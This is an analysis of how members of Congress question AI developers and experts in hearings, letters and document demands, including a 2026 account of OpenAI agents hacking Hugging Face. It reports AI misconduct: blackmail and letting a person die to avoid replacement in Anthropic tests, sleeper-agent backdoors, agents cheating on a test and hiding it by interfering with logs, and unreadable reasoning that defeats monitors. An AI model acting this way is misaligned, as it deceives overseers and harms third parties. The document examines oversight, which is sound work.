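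One possible remedy for grandstanding is to build hearings around specific proposals. LSE's *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (2024) says grandstanding will probably continue without this and without changes in Congress and the media. But committees invite proportionally fewer researchers to hearings on specific bills. A committee that wanted both less grandstanding and expert advice could call its technical witnesses back once it had a draft bill.

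Eldes, Fong and Lowande (2023), in *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, asked congressional staff to rate exchanges between members and witnesses separately for information and confrontation. Their results contradict the common view that confrontation crowds out information. They studied the oversight of federal agencies, though, and an agency that depends on Congress for its budget has more reason to tolerate rough treatment than a private company does.

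Members also choose which witnesses to question. Esterling and Park (2024), in *Flexible Estimation of Policy Preferences for Witnesses in Committee Hearings*, studied 29 hearings from 2000 to 2003 on Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans. Using a scheme Esterling had developed, they classified every sentence a member addressed to a witness as falsifiable (about facts that someone could check), opinion or anecdote. Falsifiable sentences were the most common, averaging 1.2 per member-witness pair, compared with 0.5 for opinions and 0.4 for anecdotes. Members directed more falsifiable sentences to witnesses whose policy views were close to their own.

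If members behave the same way with AI witnesses, those who fear the technology will put their factual questions to its critics, and those who welcome it will question the companies. The claims that most need checking would then get the least scrutiny. However, the evidence for this pattern depends on how witnesses' positions are measured. When Esterling and Park used a survey of witnesses' political opinions to place them on the same left–right scale as members, the pattern disappeared. It emerged when their model gave witnesses a separate scale and inferred their positions largely from who had questioned whom. They argue that this model is better because Medicare experts disagree more about cost and quality than about left and right. A direct measure of the witnesses' views on Medicare would be more convincing.

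Esterling's scheme classifies questions but not answers, so it can't show which questions get useful answers. *C-QUERI* (2025) gives researchers better material for studying this because it pairs questions with their answers from committee hearings between 2003 and early 2023.

### Who testified about AI in 2023 and 2024

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed the 15 hours of testimony by marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes.

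Leach concludes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". The paper is inconsistent about the numbers. Leach writes in one place that 21 people testified and in another that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants. The appendix names 21 people:

| Leach's label for the witness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft |
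| Industry combined with academia or ethics research | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| No link to the technology industry | 8 | Stuart Russell of Berkeley, New Hampshire's secretary of state, media executives |

On a strict count, eight of the witnesses (38%) came from industry. Three of them ran small companies and spoke at a hearing on election deepfakes, so only five came from large or leading AI companies. Including everyone with a present or past industry connection raises the share to 62%, but that figure is a poor guide to whether witnesses sided with industry. It includes Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

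Corporate witnesses made up 38% of the list, which is too few to justify "overwhelmingly" but far above their 9% share of all congressional witnesses between 1960 and 2018. The list also contains no federal officials, who normally make up a quarter of witnesses and give some of the most analytical testimony. In 2023 few officials had much experience with frontier models, which may be why the subcommittee went to the people building them.

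Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses and senators shared:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer or slow climate change, but when senators repeated such hopes they often dropped the qualification.
- Nobody can stop AI. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush.
- American companies advance American values by building AI, so regulation should not hold them back. Leach calls this belief "AI nationalism".

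Leach argues that senators got these beliefs from the industry, but in some of the paper's examples the senator spoke first. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. The Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image testified at the third. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware spoke at the first hearing about promoting AI that strengthens open markets and democracy, while the executive whom Leach quotes to introduce AI nationalism testified at the fifth. Senators may have heard these ideas from industry in private, or both groups may have taken them from the same newspapers.

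Leach writes as a critic of the industry, treating "AI" as partly a marketing term, describing language models as machines that copy and do not understand, and predicting that the technology will never live up to its promises. That prediction has held up poorly, but that doesn't mean senators were right to accept claims about future benefits without asking for evidence, and Leach's quotations are useful evidence that they did. However, only one person did the coding. That is enough to show that witnesses and senators expressed these beliefs, but to show how common the beliefs were, Leach would have had to count them and have a second reader check the categories.

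### Which dangers legislators discuss

State legislatures and governors have also been studying AI, and they often publish their conclusions. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found 31 states with AI committees and analyzed reports from the 18 that had issued them. They compared the risks in those reports with those in 65 research documents cataloged in the AI Risk Repository.

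| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 13% or 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups of people | 50% | 17% |
| Systems that people can't understand or inspect | 50% | 33% |

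The first row has two figures because Migineishvili and colleagues give 13% in their text and 16% in their table of results. The higher figure fits three reports out of 18. Either way, the difference from the research literature is large. No state committee in the sample mentioned the danger that an AI system might pursue its own goals.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The catalog's documents were written to classify AI risks, so they list more of them than a state report that may be mainly about schools or government services. States also have little to do with weapons policy, and the reports predate the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Even so, a member of Congress who relied on these reports would have learned a fair amount about bias but almost nothing about loss of control.

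The choice of witnesses may be part of the reason. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside contributors, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues think industry played an outsized part in most of the states they studied. They did not test whether committees that heard more from companies wrote less about catastrophic risks, and university researchers could also have raised those risks.

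The only count of how many members of Congress take the prospect of human-level AI seriously is an informal one from early 2026, made almost entirely by AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements about AI, and GPT-4o scored how seriously the member took the prospect. Roughly 20 members took it seriously, with no clear divide between the parties, and about a third of them were mainly concerned that China would get there first. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who trained as a physicist, was among the few with a technical background.

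The search found no substantial statement from 151 members, some of whom may still be worried. The scores were also noisy. More importantly, the count is out of date because it came before the hacking incidents, the September hearing at which senators of both parties discussed rogue agents, and the November elections.

### Congress's own experts

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to study new technology. Committees could order reports from it on scientific questions, and its staff helped them find experts and make sense of the experts' disagreements. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House, which had promised to shrink the government, eliminated the office's funding.

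Ban and colleagues found that committees invited fewer outside scientists after the office closed, rather than more to make up for the loss. They compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, with committees that had hardly used it. After the closure, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24% at the two heavy users relative to the others. A likely reason is that these committees had lost the people who knew whom to invite. The same Congress also cut all committees' staff, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the closure, and two committees are a small sample. The finding is still relevant to AI because Energy and Commerce is one of the committees most likely to write AI rules in 2027.

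Several other bodies now do parts of the job of advising Congress on technology. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also assesses new technologies. Fellowship programs lend scientists and engineers to congressional offices, usually for about a year, so fellows can help draft a bill but seldom stay to see it enforced.

The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions confidentially and does not take sides. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration in June 2026 that the service had tried using six language models to summarize bills and none had succeeded. It was therefore considering AI for smaller steps, such as identifying which bills were about to reach the House floor. Donfried advised members to come to the service first because she had little confidence in the accuracy of AI analysis. The service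 can explain what is known about a model, but members need someone who has tested the model to tell them how it behaves under test.

Within the federal government, that expertise is largely in the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models. The center answers to the president, which may limit how much committees use it. Ban and colleagues found that when the president's party did not control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses at House hearings on legislation was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from think tanks and universities was two points higher. The drop in officials was concentrated in subjects the president treated as a priority.

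From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who has signed an accord with the AI companies. If the pattern holds, Democratic chairs will be somewhat less inclined to call the government's testers to testify and more inclined to call outside testers such as METR, which depend on developers for access to models.

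## What members ask developers in hearings, and what they learn

At a typical congressional hearing, witnesses submit written testimony in advance and read a shorter version aloud. Members then take turns questioning them. Each member has five minutes, including the answers, so a two-minute answer uses nearly half of that time. A member who presses a witness on an avoided question has to give up another planned question, and the next member usually wants to ask about something else.

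The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June hearing on AI and China, shows how a member can run out of time before a developer answers his question. The only developer among the three witnesses was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who heads its policy work. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, spent much of his turn on his own views and then asked Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, which norms an international agreement on AI had to include. Mahnken began by saying that countries were a long way from any agreement. Moulton cut in because time was short, and Mahnken conceded that he had no answer. Moulton then asked how to start, and got a brief reply from Mahnken and a long one from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. By then Moulton had run over his time, and he asked Clark to answer in writing.

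Members sometimes question AI executives to make a point about energy policy rather than to learn something. At the same hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, asked Clark what share of new American generating capacity came from clean energy. Clark didn't know. Torres told him it was 90% and argued that Congress should not repeal the tax credits behind it. Seven weeks earlier, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno had cited the same figure to argue that the Biden administration had "knee capped" American energy.

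### Altman's position on licensing, from 2023 to 2026

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript, *Transcript*, the same day. Josh Hawley, then the senior Republican on the panel, called the hearing "a critical first step towards understanding what Congress should do", according to PBS's *Watch live*.

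Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, assumed that many members of Congress do not understand AI, and asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He would also write safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and require audits by independent experts. When Kennedy asked whether he was qualified to run such a system, Altman said he loved his current job.

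Kennedy asked a question that required more than a yes or a remark about the importance of safety, and he got a proposal specific enough for a lawyer to start drafting. The proposal did not settle which projects would need a license. Altman told the senators that a threshold based on the computing power used in training would be the easiest to set and that one based on a model's abilities would be more accurate, but he left it to Congress to decide which abilities counted.

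GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* noted how unusual it was for a technology executive to encourage oversight and to suggest aiming it at the few companies, including his own, that could train the largest models. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2023) also interpreted Altman as supporting licensing. Montgomery disagreed. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The law firm Pillsbury counted four senators at the hearing who supported a federal AI agency (Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and Republican Lindsey Graham), but Congress did not create one.

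The exchange is also hard to find in the official record. The U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* runs past page 1,480, and a report submitted by one advocacy group fills more than 1,200 of those pages.

Altman testified again on May 8, 2025, this time before the Senate Commerce Committee, and sounded very different from his earlier testimony. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, told the panel that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. He cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, which he described as "overwhelmingly defeated". California's legislature had passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Cruz then asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

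"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Witnesses from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave broadly agreed, and none of the four witnesses corrected Cruz about California.

The summary at the top of Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) says Altman objected to a requirement that developers vet their systems before release. His exchange with Cruz was narrower. A developer can vet a model by testing it in-house, but Cruz asked about a process in which the government decides. Cruz had already called that process heavy-handed, and few executives would have endorsed it in reply.

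Altman told Cruz that AI needs computing infrastructure, research on algorithms, and data, and that American companies would fall behind if rules restricted the data they could train on, the infrastructure they could build or the products they could offer. He was also nervous about standards arriving too early, though he did not mind a government body adopting ones that the industry had worked out. Little of this reasoning concerned a requirement to get approval before release, which might delay a product but would not stop a company from collecting data or building a data center. The disagreement is really about how long a safety review would take and what it would cost, but Cruz was out of time and did not ask about either.

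Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke next and said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval. He asked whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good, but added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works." He gave no fuller explanation in that exchange of why he had moved away from licensing. Schatz then turned to labels for AI-generated images without asking which policies Altman had in mind.

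In June 2026 Altman urged Congress to fund testing instead of requiring approvals. By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory evaluations before release. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a company can want compulsory tests and still want to decide for itself what to do about the results. But the agency Altman described in 2023 could have taken away a developer's license, so he does seem to have changed his mind about who should make the final decision. A member could clarify his current position by asking whether a company should be free to release a model that fails the test.

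### Quick questions, quick answers

Senators asked Altman many other questions at the 2025 Commerce hearing. Several were reasonable, and he committed to very little in most of his answers.

| Senator | Question | Answer | What the committee still didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell (Democrat, Washington) | Does the country need NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards? Yes or no? | Altman: not needed, but "it can be helpful". The other three: yes | Whether anyone would have to follow the standards |
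| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) | What standards or metrics does OpenAI use to check its training data and its models' answers for accuracy? | Models now make far fewer errors and cite sources, and users understand their limits | Any metric, test or error rate |
| Klobuchar | Is a risk-based approach the best way to regulate AI? | Yes | Which risks, and what the rules would require |
| Cruz | Who is winning the race, and how close is China? | American models are the best, but the lead is "not a huge amount of time" | The size of the lead, and how Altman measured it |
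| Moreno | Will OpenAI's staff work with senators' staff on protecting children? | "We'd be delighted" | What OpenAI would change, and when |

Klobuchar's question about metrics was the best of these, because a company either has metrics or doesn't. Altman described a trend instead of providing any. Klobuchar replied that she would be watching, moved on to deepfakes, and later said she would submit further questions for the record.

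Cantwell's question shows a weakness of asking for a yes or no. Three witnesses said yes, but when she followed up, Brad Smith of Microsoft explained that standards often start elsewhere, and that NIST is where they "go to be adopted". Cantwell accepted this. The three may therefore have meant only that the government should endorse standards the industry writes. Altman, the one witness who had not said yes, told Cruz a few minutes later that he was happy with that too, so the four witnesses may not have disagreed.

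Altman volunteered the most useful information he gave Moreno. After the questions on children, he added that people had begun relying on AI for life advice and emotional support, mostly in recent months, and that the industry needed to understand this and watch it very carefully. A member with time left could have asked what OpenAI had seen in its own data, but Moreno moved on to a question for CoreWeave about stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency.

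### Asking about the worst cases

Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May 2023 hearing, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Altman could explain, Blumenthal suggested that he might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus later pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Given a second chance, Altman said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", but he did not say how.

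A senator had asked the witness an easier question than he meant to, and a critic on the same panel noticed. This is a practical reason to seat critics and executives together. When executives testify only alongside other executives, as at the Commerce hearing, another witness is unlikely to notice such a mistake.

Two months later the same subcommittee heard from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In his opening statement, published as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation* (2023), Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines that would become more powerful than they are. Blumenthal began with a more familiar concern, "immediate threats to the integrity of our elections system", according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. But the hearing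 also dealt with threats to human survival a surprising amount, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, whose compiler had expected to post only a handful of quotations about them.

Amodei gave the senators a forecast that named an ability and a time frame, so they could check it, which they could not do with "quite wrong". He told them that making a biological weapon involves steps that nobody can learn from a search engine or a textbook, and that AI models could already help with some of them, though incompletely and unreliably. He said there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. In May 2025, a little under two years later, Anthropic added stronger protections to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon. This does not prove that the forecast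 was right, since the company was judging its own product against its own threshold.

In September 2024 the subcommittee instead invited people who had left the companies. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers at the company could have gotten around its controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators that outsiders underestimated how seriously the leading companies took the goal of building AI as capable as people.

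A chief executive is unlikely to volunteer a claim like Saunders's, and a senator is unlikely to know to ask about it. But Saunders had left OpenAI earlier that year and could describe only the security he had seen. To find out whether the company had since fixed the problem, the committee would have needed its current access records or somebody who still worked there. Former employees may also hold grudges, and Saunders had resigned because he had lost confidence in the company's judgment. Testimony like this is most useful to a committee as a guide to which records to request.

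At the House China hearing in June 2025, the members who asked Anthropic's Clark about danger had prepared somewhat. In his opening statement, Clark had described a test in which Claude, Anthropic's model, found out that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, though nobody had yet seen it happen in the real world.

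Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about another Anthropic experiment, in which a model named Alex could let a man named Kyle die to avoid being replaced. He asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself and, in effect, kill Kyle. Clark replied that Anthropic put models through extreme scenarios and that they sometimes took actions the company then had to study. "So the answer is yes," said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark agreed. This was good cross-examination, but it only confirmed a result that Anthropic had published the week before. Krishnamoorthi did not ask how often the model made that choice, what made it more or less likely, or what Anthropic had changed afterward.

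His staff had also run a small test, asking Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy lifestyle. Claude refused, and DeepSeek wrote the post. One prompt is weak evidence about a model's safety, and this result happened to favor the witness's company. But the test took only a few minutes and gave the committee a fact that didn't come from a developer.

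Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark whether he should be worried about the blackmail experiment, and if not, why not. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it openly, increasingly in partnership with the government's testers. No law required the companies to publish, so his reassurance depended on their continuing to do so voluntarily. In the same answer, Clark suggested that Congress think about how to make sure they did.

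Dunn followed up by asking whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that someone could build such a model, with a trigger word or phrase to set off the change, and that these "sleeper agents" were very hard to detect. He estimated that an Anthropic team would need a month to check one outside model for the problem. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," said Dunn, and turned to another witness. His second question had produced an estimate that an agency could use to work out how many testers it would need. It would have been useful to ask how likely the team was to find the trigger within a month, and whether Anthropic ran the same check on its own models.

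Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked how much the focus on safety would slow the country down. Clark compared safety features to seat belts and airbags, which had helped carmakers sell more cars, and said that so far Anthropic saw no tradeoff. Johnson said he wanted to believe it and asked Mahnken the same question. Mahnken thought that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. Neither man gave a number, though Clark could have told the committee how many weeks Anthropic had spent testing its latest model before release. Clark's answer also looks weaker now, because by September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

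Clark also told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026, then about 18 months away, and that Congress needed a federal framework before then. LaHood thanked him and yielded back his time. The forecast was striking enough to warrant asking what Anthropic based it on.

### The hearing that OpenAI did not attend

On September 30, 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing called "Rogue AI", largely because of the break-in at Hugging Face that July. Altman declined to testify. According to Roll Call, OpenAI said that the invitation had come only the Friday before and that the company was already meeting privately with members of both parties.

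Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but that explains Altman's absence better than it explains why nobody else from OpenAI testified. The private meetings probably did take place. In July, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman was due to meet Senator Mark Warner within days of OpenAI's disclosure. But such meetings leave no transcript, so senators who were not in the room can't compare what Altman told different colleagues. Executives also have an obvious reason to prefer private meetings. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang faced members in public in the first week of December, they "laid into" him, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

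Outsiders had to explain OpenAI's incident to the Senate. METR's Chris Painter gave the fullest account. As Liu reports it, OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a test of their hacking ability. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

More importantly, Painter explained the agents' motive. They had worked out how to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. He called the attack "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". Senators who had come to discuss cybersecurity were hearing about agents that deceived the people testing them. Patching a company's defenses after a break-in doesn't address an agent's tendency to conceal what it did.

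METR could tell the Senate only what OpenAI had let it see. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said there had been several such groups of agents and that METR had been able to examine one incident, over six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter also called for more public disclosure of frontier models' capabilities and of incidents involving them.

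At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret.

"Minus 12 months," said Hobbhahn.

He explained that many models work through a problem in written steps before answering, and that testers rely on reading those steps. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Gallego asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such a system. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Developers could train other models to translate the reasoning, but he thought this was "a very brittle solution".

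Gallego asked short questions on one subject, each building on the last. Within about a minute, he learned that a problem he thought lay in the future had already begun and that the experts did not know how to fix it. He did not learn how bad it was. A few odd words in a page of readable reasoning are a nuisance, but whole pages of them would make the reasoning useless to a monitor. Hobbhahn's example also came from one model that was a year old. OpenAI could have told the subcommittee how much of its current models' reasoning its own staff can read.

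Kokotajlo also raised a matter that only the companies could settle. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed cutting that share to, for example, 10% to slow the automation of the research. He put the chance that AI will be doing the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Hobbhahn told the senators that the leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. The two forecasts are close, but both men run organizations that exist because of these risks, and neither has OpenAI's internal figures. If Altman or a colleague had been present, a senator could have asked whether the estimate of around half was right.

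### When the subject is the economy

Members' questions depend a great deal on the committee. The 2025 Commerce hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening US Capabilities in Computing and Innovation", and its four witnesses all ran or represented companies that wanted cheaper power, faster permits or easier exports. Altman set aside his written testimony and talked about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that after hearing from the witnesses he would sleep better about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. He then asked each of them what they needed from the government, "in five words or less". Smith wanted "more electricians" and broader AI education. Dr. Lisa Su of AMD wanted policies that would help companies run faster.

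Even the questions about standards were partly about speed. Cantwell compared technical standards for AI to the ones that let the early internet grow, and asked whether NIST could help the industry move faster. This was a sensible question for a commerce committee. But in the hearing's first hour, senators heard a lot about electricity and hardly anything about how OpenAI decides that a model is safe to release.

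The Senate Banking Committee also treated AI largely as an economic issue in June 2026, when Elizabeth Warren worried that the public would pay if the companies' bets went wrong. That is also a serious risk, but the evidence needed to assess it is in balance sheets and loan agreements, which would not reveal an agent that tampers with its logs.

Security committees also overlook some risks. On June 4, 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on how frontier models and AI agents were changing cybersecurity. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses including a Google executive in charge of tracking hackers and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Judging by its title, the hearing was about how AI would help attackers and defenders, but the attack on Hugging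 Face the following month had no human attacker.

A large enough event can lead members to cross these boundaries. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and telecommunications networks in late July, Cantwell brought up OpenAI's disclosure from the week before. She said the federal government, including the National Laboratories and its experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security, had to lead the testing of frontier models, according to a committee statement. Fourteen months earlier, she had asked whether standards would help American companies move fast.

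### How the British Parliament gets its answers

Committees in the British Parliament question witnesses differently. Members usually agree beforehand who will cover which subject, and one member can stay on a subject for longer than five minutes while colleagues join in. Committees also begin most inquiries by inviting written evidence from anyone, which they publish. Companies can make their case at length in writing, and are sometimes blunter than they would be aloud.

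Legislators in the United States and Britain both raised copyright with OpenAI in 2023, so its answers can be compared. At the May hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pressed Altman about songwriters whose music AI companies train on. Altman said that creators deserved control over how others used their work and should benefit from the technology. Months later, in written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models, OpenAI stated that nobody could train the leading models of the time without copyrighted material.

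The second answer is far more useful to someone writing a law, because it shows what a strict consent rule would put at stake. But the blunt claim also helped OpenAI's case that the law should leave it free to train on such material. Blackburn would probably have heard something similar if she had asked Altman what would happen to his models without that material.

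## Written questions and document demands after the 2026 AI hacking incidents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked and that it suspected an AI agent. On July 21 OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible, and a week later it added that they had also compromised accounts on other companies' services. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three unnamed organizations during tests with Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The earliest of these incidents happened in April. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorized actions involving real people, organizations or accounts during the institute's own tests.

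Members of Congress learned about the incidents from the companies, the British institute and reporters. In their letters, they asked for information missing from those accounts, such as the companies' logs and the number of earlier incidents.

### Who wrote, and with what authority

| Date | Sender | Recipient | Power to compel an answer | Deadline | Information sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
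| July 31 | Andy Ogles (Republican chairman) and Delia Ramirez (senior Democrat) of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity | OpenAI | None in the letter, but Ogles's party controlled the committee's subpoenas | "As soon as possible" | A briefing |
| August 10 | Greg Casar, Doris Matsui and 27 other House Democrats | OpenAI | None | August 24 | Public release of the logs, and answers to 23 questions |
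| August 10 | Casar, Matsui and 20 other House Democrats | Anthropic | None | August 24 | Public release of the logs, and answers to 17 questions |
| September 9 | Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | OpenAI | None | September 24 | Answers to seven questions, including lists of incidents and of websites the agents used |
| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley, Republican chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee | OpenAI | A subpoena, if the senior Democrat agreed or the committee voted for one | October 1 | Answers to 16 questions, internal communications and other documents |

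The July 31 request was the only bipartisan one and the least demanding. In a two-page letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), Ogles and Ramirez asked for a briefing and included no numbered questions. They were worried that OpenAI seemed not to have noticed the activity while it was happening. They also warned that safeguards meant to keep hackers from misusing AI models can prevent security staff from using the same models to investigate an attack. A company can arrange a briefing quickly, but briefings usually leave no public record.

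Ten days later Ramirez also signed the much longer letter that Casar and colleagues sent to OpenAI. All 29 signers were in the minority and could not compel a reply.

Hawley could at least ask his committee for a subpoena. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he wanted a wide array of documents about the break-in and OpenAI's policies more generally. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) adds that the request covered detailed internal communications and the reasons for executives' decisions. None of the other letters in the table asked for internal communications. Hawley had called OpenAI's leaders "reckless" for continuing to test after staff saw agents misbehaving. Whether they were reckless depends on what they knew at the time, and messages from June would show that better than a report the company wrote in August.

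Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). People trained to read the material would have seen it, but Congress would have depended on the administration to pass on what they found.

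Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Casar and colleagues had asked OpenAI to publish its logs but had not asked it to keep them. A request to preserve logs is easy to add to any letter about an incident.

### The 23 questions to OpenAI

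In the August 10 letter, members asked when the test began, when the agents reached the internet and then Hugging Face, when OpenAI noticed, and when it first contacted Hugging Face. They also asked when OpenAI could have stopped the agents and what stopping them would have required.

They asked for the name and version of each model and what it had done, because public reporting had left it unclear whether there were two models or two versions of one. They also asked whether OpenAI was using the same models internally for other work, and whether the models had the usual safety training or were "helpful-only", meaning trained to follow instructions without refusing dangerous ones.

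Members asked whether OpenAI had monitored the agents during the test, and whether it did so as closely as in its other pre-release tests. Some of these questions came from news stories. After Reuters reported that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests, members asked OpenAI in the letter to describe each case. It is hard for a congressional office to know to ask this unless someone inside the company has already talked to a reporter.

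On past incidents, members asked OpenAI how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had gone beyond what the company had authorized. They asked whether each case occurred in training, an evaluation or ordinary internal work, and how many cases OpenAI had disclosed to a government agency, anyone affected or the public. They also asked whether any model had tried to weaken the company's control over later models.

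Two questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for classifying how dangerous a model is and deciding which safeguards it needs. Members asked what level OpenAI had assigned to the models, who assigned it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. They also brought up OpenAI's February 2026 release of a model that it rated high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not added certain safeguards against misaligned behavior, meaning behavior the developer does not intend. It had reasoned that the model could not work on its own for long periods, though it acknowledged that it lacked good tests of that ability. In the break-in, agents pursued a goal for days, so members had good reason to ask whether OpenAI still stood by that reasoning.

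One question was whether OpenAI believed it had found every unauthorized action and, if so, on what basis. The last was what the company still did not know about the incident.

Members also asked for the exact task and scoring rules that OpenAI had given the agents, and for the agents' written reasoning. They asked whether OpenAI had told the maintainers of the affected software about the flaws its models discovered. They also asked whether training had resumed, because Sam Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI "paused training" after the incident.

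### OpenAI's reply of August 31

OpenAI answered a week late. In the meantime, on August 26, it published a 37-page technical report, and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis. The page counts come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Much of OpenAI's reply to Congress referred members to these two reports and other public documents.

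They did answer most of the questions about the timeline. The Next Web's account of OpenAI's report says agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26 and used Hugging Face credentials between July 10 and 12. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, they connected it to the break-in. But the company may have noticed signs of trouble earlier. Casar pointed out that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the company had let its evaluations continue both times.

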